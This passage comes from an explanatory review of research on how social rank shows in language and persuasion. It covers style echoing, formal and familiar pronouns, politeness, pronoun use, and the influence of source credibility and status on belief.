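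*Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon* reports an experiment that assigned power at random. The researchers recruited 40 young adults who did not know each other and made 12 of them judges, 12 workers and 16 collaborators. Each worker pitched a business idea to each judge in a five-minute conversation, giving 144 conversations. Judges could raise a worker's pay, so the workers depended on them. The collaborators discussed ideas in pairs with equal power.

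The researchers used the Zelig Quotient, a measure that Jones and colleagues introduced in 2014. It takes a person's average use of nine categories of function words across all their conversations, then calculates how far the person moved from that average towards a particular partner's style (a positive score) or away from it (a negative score). Length should affect the quotient less than it affects the coordination score, because the quotient uses the percentage of words in each category, which is not automatically higher in a long turn. However, the average came from the same conversations that were scored. If a worker changed style in the same way for all twelve judges, the change would become part of the average and the score would not reflect it.

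*Linguistic Style Accommodation Shapes Impression Formation and Rapport in Computer-Mediated-Communication* (Muir, Joinson and colleagues, 2017) reports two more experiments of this kind, run by instant message. In the second, the same 30 people played both roles.

| Experiment | Judges and workers | Workers' average | Judges' average | Collaborators' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 24 people | −0.11 | −0.26 | −0.26 and −0.24 |
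| Instant message, one role each | 26 people | −0.16 | −0.23 | −0.21 and −0.24 |
| Instant message, both roles | 30 people | −0.09 | −0.22 | no such group |

All the averages are negative, so people generally moved away from their partners' style. But workers moved away less than judges in all three experiments. The difference was large in the face-to-face experiment (d = 1.31) and clear in the one where the same people played both roles. It was borderline in the first messaging experiment, where workers were not significantly more likely than judges to converge in a given conversation.

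The collaborators behaved much like the judges, which suggests that low power made people echo more, not that high power made them echo less. In the face-to-face experiment, the collaborators felt less powerful than the workers (about 1.9 against 2.8 on a five-point scale) but did not echo as much. Needing something from the other person seems to have mattered more than feeling powerless, as Emerson's account of dependence would predict.

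However, the researchers found no effect of power when they reanalysed the face-to-face conversations with style matching. This is not surprising, because style matching cannot show which person adapted, but it means that the finding depends on the Zelig Quotient.

The experiments also raise doubts about whether people echo to win approval. Face to face, the difference in echoing between workers and judges appeared among people who cared little about the impression they made, but not among those who cared a lot. It also appeared among people high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to exploit others. Workers who echoed more felt they had clicked less with the judge. They may have cared more about getting paid than about being liked. The personality results need replicating, though, because the analysis used more than 400 observations from only 40 people.

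Judges liked workers more when the workers echoed them face to face, but Muir and colleagues found no such benefit in instant messages. When judges echoed workers in messages, the workers reported less rapport. These results weaken the suggestion that echoing helps candidates win elections on Wikipedia, where people also communicate in writing.

### Direction, size and cause

The experiments make it likely that people echo more when they depend on the person they are talking to. The best real-world evidence pointing the same way is still the change in administrators' writing after promotion, and the next step would be to repeat that comparison with length controlled. The gap between lawyers and Justices is now weak evidence. Doyle and colleagues also cite an analysis of Court transcripts in which, on some features, Justices adapted more to lawyers than lawyers did to Justices.

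The size of the effect is much less certain. The experimental d of 1.31 is not comparable with the 0.2 from Wikipedia, because each person's score in the experiment was an average over twelve conversations, which removes much of the random variation and so makes d larger. The comparison also included only 24 people, so by a rough calculation d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.2. In everyday conversation, the effect is probably small and may be absent for many markers.

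More recent studies have broadened the question but not settled it. *Follow my language* (2018) looked for an effect of power on sentence structure as well as on words, and *Social position as a constraint on linguistic alignment* (Heath and Huette, 2025) examines status alongside demographic differences between speakers. The main studies all used English, and a measure that relies partly on articles would have to be changed for a language such as Russian, which has none.

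Random assignment shows that something about being a worker made people echo more. But the workers pitched ideas while the judges evaluated those ideas, so the different tasks could explain some of the difference in echoing. To rule this out, researchers would need to give both people the same task and let only one control the pay.

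## How does status show in the pronouns people choose?

In many languages, a single pronoun can show who outranks whom, whereas echoing is too faint for a listener to notice in one conversation. French, German, Italian and Spanish have a familiar and a formal word for "you", and a speaker has to choose between them. English has only one "you", so researchers who study English count how often people of different rank say "I" and "we".

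### The familiar and the formal "you"

Brown and Gilman (1960), in *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*, traced the two forms back to Latin and called them T and V, after *tu* and *vos*. In ancient Latin, people said *tu* to one person and *vos* to several. In the fourth century they began to say *vos* to the emperor as well, for reasons that are still uncertain. One possible reason is that two emperors then shared the office, so addressing one implied addressing both. Another is that an emperor spoke for his whole people, and sometimes called himself *nos*, "we". Or the plural may have suggested power, as the English word "great" can mean large or important.

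The polite plural spread from the emperor to other powerful people. Between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, depending on the language, its use settled into a rule that the more powerful person said T and received V. Nobles said T to common people, masters to servants and parents to children, and all of them received V in return. Brown and Gilman called this pattern non-reciprocal. Anyone who overheard such an exchange could tell which person had power over the other. People of equal rank used the same form with each other, which was V in the upper classes and T in the lower.

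Equals also gradually began to distinguish between people they were close to and people they were not. Brown and Gilman called this closeness solidarity. It comes from similarities that tend to make people think alike, such as family, religion or profession. Unlike power, it is always mutual, because if A belongs to B's profession then B belongs to A's. The pronouns that express it are therefore mutual too, so equals who were close said T to each other, and equals who were not close said V to each other.

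Power and solidarity sometimes led to different pronouns. A customer had more power than a waiter but was not close to him, so the customer would say T to him based on power but V based on solidarity. A child had less power than a parent but was close to them, so the child would say V based on power but T based on solidarity. Well into the nineteenth century, people in these situations chose pronouns by power. By the 1950s they mostly chose by solidarity, so the customer and the waiter both said V, and the parent and the child both said T.

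Brown and Gilman's best evidence for the change was a questionnaire they gave to foreign students visiting Boston in 1957 and 1958. They analysed the answers of 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians. The questionnaire included six relationships where the two rules conflict, such as customer and waiter or employer and employee. For these, the students gave the old non-reciprocal answer in only 11 per cent of cases for French, 12 per cent for German and 27 per cent for Italian.

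These figures may be too low for the three countries as a whole. The students were all men from professional families in large cities, and they reported what they would say rather than being recorded in conversation. Most of the French students thought it would be shockingly bad taste to say T to a waiter, and a man who sometimes did so might not have admitted it. The direction of the change is better supported, because Brown and Gilman could compare the answers with plays, letters and legal records from earlier centuries.

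Power also kept some influence over who could propose moving from V to T. The suggestion was supposed to come from the older, richer or more senior person. A junior clerk and a director who both said T might therefore sound like equals, although only the director had been free to propose it.

Brown and Gilman thought that the non-reciprocal pattern suited societies where birth fixed a person's rank, and that people came to dislike it as societies became more open and egalitarian. During the French Revolution, the Committee of Public Safety condemned V as a feudal remnant and ordered everyone to say T. In seventeenth-century England, Quakers said "thou", the English T, to people of every rank. One convert, Thomas Ellwood, wrote that his father beat him with his fists for it.

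Brown and Gilman's comparison of living languages gives similar but much weaker evidence. Speakers of Afrikaans, Hindi and Gujarati reported many more non-reciprocal uses than the Europeans did, including between husband and wife in the Indian languages. But there were only two informants from South Africa and two from India. Societies also differ in many ways besides how open they are, so a handful of comparisons cannot show that openness caused the change.

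English speakers gave up "thou" and now mark rank with names and titles. In Brown and Gilman's example, an American father calls his son "Jim" but does not expect the son to call him "Jack". Unlike pronouns, though, names can usually be avoided. Students who have just earned a doctorate are supposed to start calling their former professors by their first names, but anyone who finds this presumptuous can just say "you" for a few months. A French speaker cannot avoid the choice this way, because even a sentence without a pronoun, such as *Dites quelque chose* ("Say something"), has a verb form that shows which "you" the speaker has chosen.

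### How rank affects a request

English speakers can also show respect in how they phrase a request. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, tried to explain such choices in every language, starting from English, Tamil (spoken in South India) and Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico). In their theory, a request threatens the hearer's "face", which includes the wish to be left free to act. The more serious the threat, the more politely the speaker will phrase the request. They expressed the seriousness, or weight, of a request as a sum:

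Weight = social distance + the hearer's power over the speaker + the size of the imposition

Suppose a teacher needs someone to take her Friday class, and we score distance, power and imposition from 1 to 5, using invented numbers. If she asks a colleague who is a friend, the distance is 1, the colleague's power is 1 and the imposition is 3, for a total of 5. "Can you take my class on Friday?" will probably do. If she asks the principal, whom she knows equally well, the principal's power is 4 and the total rises to 8. She might say, "I was wondering whether you could possibly take my class on Friday." If the principal asked her the same favour, the total would be 5 again.

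If she asks a teacher from another school she has never met, the distance is 4, the power is 1 and the imposition is 3. The total is again 8, so she should be as polite to the stranger as to the principal. A polite request is therefore poor evidence that the hearer has power, unless we also know how well the two people know each other and how much the speaker is asking for.

Lim reports in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that critics have objected most often to the claim that the theory holds in all cultures. One difficulty is that "power" and "distance" may not mean the same thing everywhere. People may keep away from a senior person in some places but be close to one in others, so the two may not simply be added together. Another is that the theory treats politeness as a way to soften a threat, but some languages require respectful forms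 even when there is no threat. Japanese speakers, for example, choose between plain and polite verb endings even when they remark on the weather. Brown and Levinson could reply that the formula describes only the choices the grammar leaves open, but it would then explain much less.

Brown and Levinson's formula also fits some English office e-mail poorly. Fragale, Sumanth and colleagues (2012) studied verbal deference, meaning wording that shows a willingness to yield to the other person's preferences, in a year of messages at a division of the energy company Enron and then in a group of management professionals. People deferred most to peers of about the same rank, especially if they were worried about keeping their own standing. The formula predicts the most deference towards superiors if other things are equal, but they may not have been, since peers might ask each other for larger favours.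 Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that the more deferential writer has the lower rank.

### Why lower-ranking people say "I" more

The main evidence that rank affects the use of "I" and "we" comes from five studies by Kacewicz and colleagues, which included real e-mails and groups with a randomly chosen leader. According to The American Scholar, higher-status people used "I", "me" and "my" less than lower-status people, and "you", "we" and "us" more. The pattern appeared in both speech and writing.

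In an invented example, a student writes to a professor, "I was ill last week and I haven't finished my essay. Could I have until Monday?" Four of these 16 words, or 25 per cent, are I-words. The professor replies, "Of course. You can have until Monday, and we can talk about it on Tuesday if you like." These 18 words include no I-words, one we-word and two uses of "you".

Kacewicz and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that people of low rank attend more to themselves and people of high rank attend more to others. In this explanation, people who are sure of their position don't have to keep checking whether they are making a mistake, so they have more attention left for everyone else. This attention need not be kind, since a manager thinking about which employee to dismiss is also attending to others.

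The explanation would fit the student and the professor, but a simpler one would be that the student's request calls for those words. She can hardly ask for an extension without mentioning her illness and her essay, and she would use the same words if she felt completely secure. The American Scholar makes a related objection. Linguists who study social status usually compare two ways of saying the same thing, such as "yes" and "yup", so that only the style differs. "I" and "you" refer to different people, so a count of them reflects what someone is talking about more than how they talk.

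The finding can still be true despite the objection, but it is unclear why lower-ranking people talk about themselves. They may be insecure, or they may have to describe a need, since the weaker party is usually the one who needs something, as in Emerson's account of dependence.

Because the leaders were chosen at random, personality can't explain their choice of pronouns, but the task of leading might explain it as well as status does. Someone organising a group will naturally say "we should start with the budget" and "could you check the figures?", and a junior assistant told to run the same meeting would probably say much the same. The experiments on echoing have the same weakness.

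College applicants all write to the same kind of reader for the same purpose, so comparing their essays removes differences in role. In his book on pronouns, discussed in The American Scholar, Pennebaker reports that students from higher socioeconomic backgrounds use fewer I-words in these essays. But the applicants may have different things to write about, since a student who has held a job to support her family has a reason to tell her own story that a wealthier student may lack. Pennebaker also found that older people use fewer I-words than younger people and that men use fewer than women, but age and sex affect many things besides status.

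Academy Awards speeches allow a similar comparison, because every winner is accepting a prize. *Academy Awards Speeches Reflect Social Status, Cinematic Roles, and Winning Expectations* (2018) reports that directors referred to themselves less than actors did, and treats directors as the higher-status group. Directors give actors orders on set, but at the ceremony the winning actor is often more famous than the winning director, and neither depends on the other. The study also found that actors told stories while directors spoke more analytically. People who tell stories about their own lives say "I" a lot, so this difference in speaking style could explain the result without any difference in status.

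Politeness could also increase the use of "I", because many polite phrases contain the word. "I was wondering if I could have the report" has two I-words, while "Send me the report" has one. If politeness were the main reason, people should say "I" most to those they are most polite to, who would be their peers in the offices that Fragale and colleagues studied. If attention to rank were the main reason, they should say "I" most to their superiors. Researchers could test this by counting I-words and deferential phrases in the same e-mails.

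Mood may also explain why people of lower status say "I" more. People who are distressed or depressed tend to use more I-words, and a low position can be distressing. This explanation is close to the one about attention, since worried people think about themselves. But if mood is the cause, a contented junior employee should say "I" no more than the boss does. Pennebaker also found that when people received testosterone injections, their pronoun use changed as their hormone levels rose and fell. Their rank presumably did not change from week to week, so something other than rank must also affect how often a person says "I".

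### Feeling powerful and sounding powerful

If security frees people from thinking about themselves, then people who feel powerful should say "I" less, whatever their job title. Körner and colleagues collected data in two studies to check this. In the first, people wrote general descriptions of themselves. In the second, another 200 adults, all employed, described themselves in their professional role. Strangers rated the writers in both studies.

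The table shows how the share of I-words correlated with each rating. A negative number means that people with higher ratings used fewer I-words.

| Correlation with I-words | General self-description | Description of professional role |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's own sense of power | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Writer's own dominance | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Writer's own prestige | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Power, as rated by strangers | −0.09 | 0.01 |
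| Dominance, as rated by strangers | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Prestige, as rated by strangers | 0.06 | 0.01 |

People who felt powerful said "I" as often as other people did, or slightly more often. By a rough calculation that combines the two studies, the true correlation is unlikely to be below about −0.05, so it is doubtful that powerful people say "I" even slightly less in this kind of writing. The second study also asked people how much power they had at work, which is closer to actual rank, and the correlation with I-words was −0.02.

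This is evidence against the attention explanation, but it is not conclusive. The researchers asked everyone to write about themselves, which left little room for attention to others. The writers also had no partner who ranked above or below them. Kacewicz and colleagues studied people in groups and in correspondence, and rank may affect pronouns only when people have someone to compare themselves with.

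The short texts were detailed enough to reveal some links between power and wording. The link between tentative words such as "maybe" and a lower sense of power was stronger in the second study (−0.28) than in the first, and this time Körner and colleagues had predicted it. Words such as "should" and "would" also went with a lower sense of power in the second study (−0.20). In both studies, people who felt powerful used negations less often. So hedging is a better sign of how powerful a writer feels than the use of "I" is, at least in self-descriptions.

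Some other results depended on the topic. In the general self-descriptions, people who felt powerful used fewer words for negative emotions (−0.23), but this link nearly disappeared when people wrote about their jobs (−0.03), perhaps because they avoid emotional language in that context. Prestige was linked to a positive tone in both studies (0.21 and 0.24). No category of words was consistently linked to dominance, so people who rule by fear may not be easy to recognise from their vocabulary.

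Strangers judged the writers' sense of power more accurately than these small correlations would suggest. The average of five strangers' ratings of a writer's power correlated with the writer's own sense of power at 0.50 in the first study and 0.37 in the second. This agreement weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for how positively the writers had described themselves. The strangers evidently drew on what the writers said as well as the categories of words they used. They also rated writers who often said "I" as slightly less dominant, although those writers did not consistently see themselves that way.

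Frequent use of "I" has little or no link to narcissism, though many people take it as a sign of self-importance rather than low status. In *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns revisited*, Carey, Brucks and colleagues (2015) tested 4,811 people in five laboratories, using five measures of narcissism, two languages (English and German) and several kinds of public and private speech and writing. This large sample gave a correlation of 0.01 between narcissism and I-words, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04.

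Pennebaker, one of the researchers on that study, took a different view in an e-mail to The American Scholar, writing that arrogant people use fewer I-words. If narcissism is a fair measure of arrogance, the large study does not support him either, since it found no link between narcissism and I-words in either direction. Both results are reasons not to judge a stranger's character by how often they say "I".

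### Does "we" make a leader?

It is easy to confuse the claims that leaders say "we" more, that saying it helps people become leaders, and that listeners hear it as a sign of power. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a newly appointed principal might start saying "we" because she now speaks for the school, even if the word didn't help her get the job and no one noticed the change.

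The claim that leaders say "we" more has the best support, because Kacewicz and colleagues found it even when leaders were chosen at random. Becoming a leader therefore seems to make people say "we" more, though this may be because of what leaders have to do. There is less support for a link between saying "we" and feeling powerful. In their first study, Körner and colleagues listed the word categories that correlated above 0.12 with any of the traits, and we-words were not among them. The word "our" correlated with a lower sense of power (−0.24), though it was one of more than 2,000 words they checked.

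Rank cannot be the only influence, since people in the same position do not all talk alike. In *Language as a Marker of CEO Transition and Company Performance*, Kacewicz (2013) studied how chief executives answered questions in quarterly conference calls at 215 companies, comparing the departing executive's last year with the successor's first. Both held the top job, but their language differed in ways that she connects with the old executive's detachment from the company and the new one's efforts to fit in. Language and company performance also predicted each other, so the way an executive speaks may partly result from how well the company is doing.

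The same question about cause and effect applies to the claim that saying "we" helps people become leaders. *Power through 'Us'* (Steffens and Haslam, 2013) analysed 84 campaign speeches by the two main candidates for prime minister in Australia's 43 federal elections from 1901 to 2010. Candidates usually gave these speeches about a month before the vote. In 33 of the 41 elections with speeches from both candidates, the winner had said "we" and "us" more often than the loser.

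Winners used "we" and "us" about 119 times per speech on average, and losers about 74 times. The winners' speeches were also about 18 per cent longer, which explains some of the gap, so Steffens and Haslam controlled for length in a statistical model. In that model, an extra 63 uses of either word multiplied the odds of winning by 2.24, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into about 69 per cent. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.24 to 4.06. The effect did not clearly differ by party.

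They also report that winners said "we" or "us" once every 79 words and losers once every 136. These figures make the gap look larger than it is because they average each candidate's own rate, and a few speeches with hardly any we-words greatly raise the losers' average. Dividing total words by total we-words gives about one every 68 words for winners and one every 92 for losers.

Steffens and Haslam interpret the result through social identity theory, which holds that people think of themselves partly as members of groups. They argue that voters support a leader who seems to be one of them and to speak for them, and that saying "we" helps a leader seem that way. The attention explanation is different: leaders say "we" because they are thinking about others. The results for "I" fit that explanation poorly. Winners said "I" and "me" about 39 times per speech, compared with about 29 for losers,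 and there was no sign that saying "I" less helped a candidate win. But these were campaign speeches rather than conversations, and both candidates already led a major party, so the comparison is weak evidence about people of different rank.

Two people read all the speeches and classified each use of "we" by who the candidate meant. They agreed on 85 per cent of cases in a sample of nine speeches.

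| Who "we" or "us" referred to | Uses by winners | Uses by losers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's party | 1,891 | 1,857 | 34 |
| The government | 1,670 | 389 | 1,281 |
| The nation | 1,337 | 798 | 539 |
| Another group | 91 | 51 | 40 |
| Total | 4,989 | 3,095 | 1,894 |

About two-thirds of the winners' extra uses of "we" referred to the government. A prime minister seeking re-election can say "we have kept our promises" and mean the government, but the leader of the opposition usually cannot. If sitting prime ministers win more often than challengers for other reasons, winners will say "we" more even if the word has no effect on voters. The analysis controlled for speech length and party ideology, but not for who was already in office. Repeating it with that control would show how much of the link between "we" and winning remains.

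Winners also used "we" to mean the nation more often than losers did. This is harder to explain by who was in office, since any candidate can speak of "we Australians". This part of the result best fits Steffens and Haslam's theory, but they acknowledge that popularity could come first. Although the speeches came before the elections, some candidates may already have been popular when they gave them, and candidates who can tell that the public supports them may feel entitled to speak for the whole country.

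The evidence is least clear on whether listeners hear "we" as powerful. Steffens and Haslam cite experiments in which people found leaders more charismatic when they used more "we" language. Charisma may help someone gain power, but it is not the same as having it. In other experiments, people who read about a relationship described with "we" judged it closer than people who read "she and I". This suggests listeners associate the word with closeness, which is nearer to what Brown and Gilman called solidarity than to power. In the first study by Körner and colleagues, strangers did rate power, but there was no clear sign that they used "we" to judge it.

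People are also not very good at interpreting these small words. Pennebaker told The American Scholar that when he asks an audience whether men or women use more pronouns or articles, most people get most of the answers wrong. In a study of about 100,000 blog posts, readers who could use everything in a post, including its subject, guessed the writer's sex correctly 55 to 65 per cent of the time. A computer that only counted function words was right 72 per cent of the time.

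## When does a speaker's status make a claim more persuasive?

A speaker's rank may affect what listeners believe as well as how they talk. A history teacher who finds a lesson plan more convincing because her principal proposed it may be making a mistake, or she may be right to think that principals know more about planning lessons. Authority bias is any weight she gives to the principal's status beyond what the principal's knowledge warrants, so researchers can identify it only if they know how much weight that knowledge warrants.

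### How much extra weight is justified?

Suppose an expert answers 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in some field correctly, and a novice answers 60 per cent. A listener with no other information should be 80 per cent confident in an answer from the expert and 60 per cent confident in the same answer from the novice. The difference in accuracy justifies this gap of 20 percentage points. A listener who is 95 per cent confident in the expert's answer has a bias of 15 points, while one who is only 70 per cent confident defers too little, by 10 points.

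Now suppose the two disagree, and that each makes mistakes independently of the other. Over 100 questions, both will be right on about 48 and both wrong on about 8, which leaves 44 disagreements. The expert will be right in 32 of them and the novice in 12:

P(expert right, given that they disagree) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

If the novice must choose between the two answers, she should always choose the expert's, because it is right in 32 of the 44 cases and hers is right in only 12. So a person who always yields is not necessarily biased, and a researcher cannot tell whether people yield too much just by counting how often they yield.

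Deferring to the expert is a mistake when the novice knows something that these averages leave out. Suppose she has looked up the answer, and people who look it up are right 95 per cent of the time. If the expert, answering from memory, disagrees with her, the expert has only about a 17 per cent chance of being right. She would also be wrong to give extra weight to status from another field. A principal who is right about school budgets 80 per cent of the time may be right about the causes of the First World War only 60 per cent of the time, like everyone else in the room.

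### The same article under two names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the best-known early experiment on this question. Yale students read identical articles attributed to different sources. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94 per cent of the class considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1 per cent for *Pravda*. The other articles, each with its own trusted and distrusted source, were about selling antihistamines without a prescription, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas.

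The researchers wrote two versions of each article, which used the same facts but reached opposite conclusions, so that either source could plausibly have written either version. Five days before the students read the articles, the researchers measured their opinions in what looked like a national survey. One of the researchers then came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out the articles. Each student read two articles from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones.

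The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions, which gave 122 readings for each kind of source. Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's conclusion after reading it, then subtracted how often they moved away. The net figure was 28 readings (23.0 per cent) for trusted sources and 8 (6.6 per cent) for distrusted ones.

The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84 and 82 per cent of the quiz questions correctly, but the source's name affected whether they accepted the argument. Among students who had not agreed with the conclusion beforehand, 50 per cent thought the facts justified it when the source was trusted, compared with 37 per cent when it was not.

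The effect varied a lot by topic. For the submarine article, the net change was 36 per cent with Oppenheimer's name and zero with *Pravda*'s. For the article on cinemas, a film gossip columnist whom few students trusted did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine (17 against 13 per cent). With about 30 readers for each, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the students may also have thought that a film columnist would know about cinemas.

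It is unclear how much of the overall difference was bias. Nobody measured how often these sources were right, and it seems reasonable to trust Oppenheimer more than *Pravda* about atomic submarines. Trust also differs from rank. *Pravda* was the official newspaper of a ruling party, so its low rating can't have come from a lack of power.

Hovland and Weiss also pointed out that no students read the articles without a name, so the experiment could not show whether a trusted name made the articles more persuasive or a distrusted name made them less so. A review by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, supports the second reading. In the experiments they combined, messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than the same messages with no source. They suggest that people assume a source is credible unless they hear otherwise. If so, the principal's name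 may add little to a plan that teachers would have found sensible anyway.

A name can also change what people take a statement to mean. The psychologist Solomon Asch made this objection in 1948 to experiments in which people rated short quotations under different names. One quotation said that a little rebellion now and then is a good thing. People who believed Thomas Jefferson wrote it could take "rebellion" to mean lively political protest, while people who believed Lenin wrote it could take it to mean revolution. The two groups would then rate the quotation differently because they were judging different claims, even if they gave both men equal weight. Hovland and Weiss used whole articles, which leave less room for different readings than a single sentence does.

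### What remains after a month

Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later. The net change had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12 per cent for trusted sources, and risen by 7.4 points to about 14 per cent for distrusted ones. The source no longer made any real difference.

The rise for distrusted sources is an example of the sleeper effect, a delayed increase in persuasion after people hear a message along with a reason to doubt it. Hovland and two colleagues named it in 1949, after they found that an army film changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They suggested that people at first discount a message from a suspect source, then remember the message and forget where it came from. But among the Yale students who had not agreed with a distrusted source at first, 55 per cent could still name it after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore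 proposed that people may remember the source but no longer think of it when they think about the topic.

A net rise of nine readings out of 122 is weak evidence, and later experiments gave conflicting results. That is unsurprising, because the typical experiment had only 27 people in the group with a reason for doubt, too few to detect a small effect. Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 sets of data to get a clearer answer. They distinguished two kinds of sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, people with a reason for doubt become more persuaded over time than people who never saw the message. In a relative one, the doubters hold steady while people who heard the message from a trusted source become less persuaded.

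Overall, they found only the relative effect. Agreement rose slightly among people who had a reason to doubt the message (d = 0.08), but it rose just as much among people who had seen no message. Agreement fell among people who had been given a reason to accept the message, such as a credible source (d = −0.23).

An absolute effect appeared (d of about 0.25) when the reason for doubt came after the message and people had been able and motivated to think about the arguments. Most of the evidence for it came from experiments that used a disclaimer, such as a note that the message was false. When the only reason for doubt was a source that lacked credibility, the average increase was 0.02. Even when people learned about such a source after the message, the increase was 0.09, which could be due to chance. There is therefore little evidence that people become more persuaded over time by a speaker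 they distrusted, and much stronger evidence that a trusted speaker's advantage fades.

Two more recent papers build on this idea. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2016) reports that weak arguments from credible sources became more persuasive after a delay. This version may matter more for authority, because a respected person's bad argument could become more persuasive once listeners stop thinking about how bad it was. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* uses the original idea to explain why warnings on false news stories help only briefly.

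### When listeners rely on expertise

Some early experiments found that experts persuaded people more, some found no difference, and a few found that experts persuaded people less. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tried to explain these mixed results with the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments. People who are willing and able to do this take the central route to persuasion and are influenced mostly by the quality of the arguments. Others take the peripheral route, relying on a simple cue such as the speaker's expertise. The model therefore predicts that expertise will matter most to listeners who have little reason to think hard.

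Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this with 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recorded proposal that all final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things at random:

- Half the students heard that the change might begin the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it might begin in ten years.
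- Half heard that the proposal came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school.
- Half heard eight strong arguments, backed by statistics and other data, and half heard eight weak ones, which relied on quotations and personal opinion.

The table shows how much each group favoured the exam, roughly in standard deviations from the average. Students who heard no proposal scored −0.18.

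| Arguments | Next year, commission | Next year, high school class | In ten years, commission | In ten years, high school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam would affect the students, the source changed their attitude by about 0.1 on average, and the quality of the arguments changed it by about 1.1. When the exam was ten years away, so that the students would never sit it, the source changed their attitude by about 0.7 and the arguments by about 0.3. These students liked the exam better when the commission argued for it badly than when the high school class argued for it well, although that difference could be due to chance.

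The finding that expertise mattered more when the exam was far away was only just statistically significant, and each group had about 18 students. But two other experiments found a similar pattern with different cues. Chaiken (1980) compared likable and unlikable speakers, and Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, compared sports celebrities with ordinary people in advertisements. In both, the cue had more influence on people with less at stake. Likability and fame are not the same as rank, so these results are stronger evidence about speaker cues in general than about status.

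Students in the Missouri experiment rated the strong arguments much higher than the weak ones (8.9 against 4.5 on an 11-point scale), but the two sources differed much less in how qualified they seemed (6.8 against 5.7). The experiment therefore doesn't show that arguments matter more than expertise in general. Strong arguments also did more than the commission's name to make a speaker seem qualified. Listeners evidently judge expertise partly from what a speaker says, so a person without a title can gain some of the same credibility by arguing well.

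Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) object to the division into two routes. They argue that people weigh evidence by a single process, and that a speaker's expertise is evidence just as a statistic is. In the Missouri experiment, the students learned about the source from a brief description but heard the arguments at length, so those willing to think had far more to consider in the arguments. On this view, a detailed account of a speaker's record might matter most to people who think hard. The objection fits the worked example above, where the expert's 80 per cent record is a good reason to believe them.

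Johnson and Eagly also point out that researchers have used "involvement" to mean different things. The Missouri students had a practical stake in the exam. Someone whose involvement comes from a deeply held value may respond differently, because the value gives them a reason to resist even a good argument.

People with less power often have a lot at stake. If the principal's plan would change the teacher's own lessons, the model predicts that she will examine its merits closely and care less about who proposed it. But she also depends on the principal's good opinion, and may say she agrees even if she doesn't. The Missouri students needed nothing from the commission, so the experiment can't show how a personal stake and dependence on the speaker combine.

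### Rank as a sign of ability

In all these experiments, people learned about a source they would never meet. *Status characteristics and social interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) presents status characteristics theory, which instead deals with people who work on a task together. A status characteristic is a feature, such as military rank or education, that people associate with ability and value more in some forms than others. Education affects expectations in almost any setting, while some characteristics, such as skill at mathematics, are relevant to only a few tasks.

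According to the theory, people who share a task notice that they differ in status and expect the higher-status person to do better, unless they have reason to think the difference is irrelevant. The group therefore gives that person more chances to speak and accepts more of their suggestions, even if nobody has any evidence of who is good at the task. For example, a committee choosing new software might defer to a surgeon, even though surgery has nothing to do with software.

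To measure deference, researchers in this tradition have two people answer the same series of hard questions, such as which of two patterns contains more white. Each person gives a first answer, learns the partner's answer and then gives a final one. The researchers control what each person learns about the partner's answers, so they can create as many disagreements as they need. Deference is then:

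Deference = disagreements in which the person switches to the partner's answer / all disagreements

In an invented example, a sergeant disagrees with an officer on 20 questions and switches to the officer's answer on 9, which gives him a deference score of 0.45. With a partner of lower rank, he switches on only 5 of 20, for a score of 0.25. The difference of 0.20 is the effect of rank. A researcher could use the same measure for any two parties that answer the same questions, including two language models.

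Berger and colleagues tested the theory on 180 Air Force sergeants. Those working with a commissioned officer formed low expectations of their own performance, while those working with a lower-ranking airman formed high ones. Both groups were sergeants, so their own ability or personality is unlikely to explain the difference.

If officers are no better at the task than sergeants, any extra confidence in an officer's answers is bias as defined above. That bias may do no harm, because two equally accurate people are each right in half of their disagreements. Deferring to an officer makes a sergeant less accurate on average only if the sergeant is the better judge.

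A sergeant might also yield out of habit or caution while still believing his own answer is right. In the standard procedure, experimenters try to prevent this by telling both people that the aim is a correct final answer, which leaves them free to use or ignore the other's advice. This probably helps, but a long habit of deferring to officers may persist during the experiment.

### Sounding powerful

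Listeners who don't know a speaker's rank may infer it from how the person talks. Much of the research on this began with courtroom speech. In *Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) used more than 150 hours of recordings from criminal trials in Durham County, North Carolina, to identify witnesses' speaking styles.

Researchers call one of these styles "powerless" speech. Its features, according to Körner and colleagues, are hedges such as "sort of", intensifiers such as "very", hesitations, polite forms, questions added to the end of statements, and pointing phrases such as "over there". "Powerful" speech lacks these features. A witness using the powerful style might say, "The car was blue, and it left at nine." In the powerless style, this could become, "Well, um, I think the car was sort of blue, and it left at nine, didn't it?"

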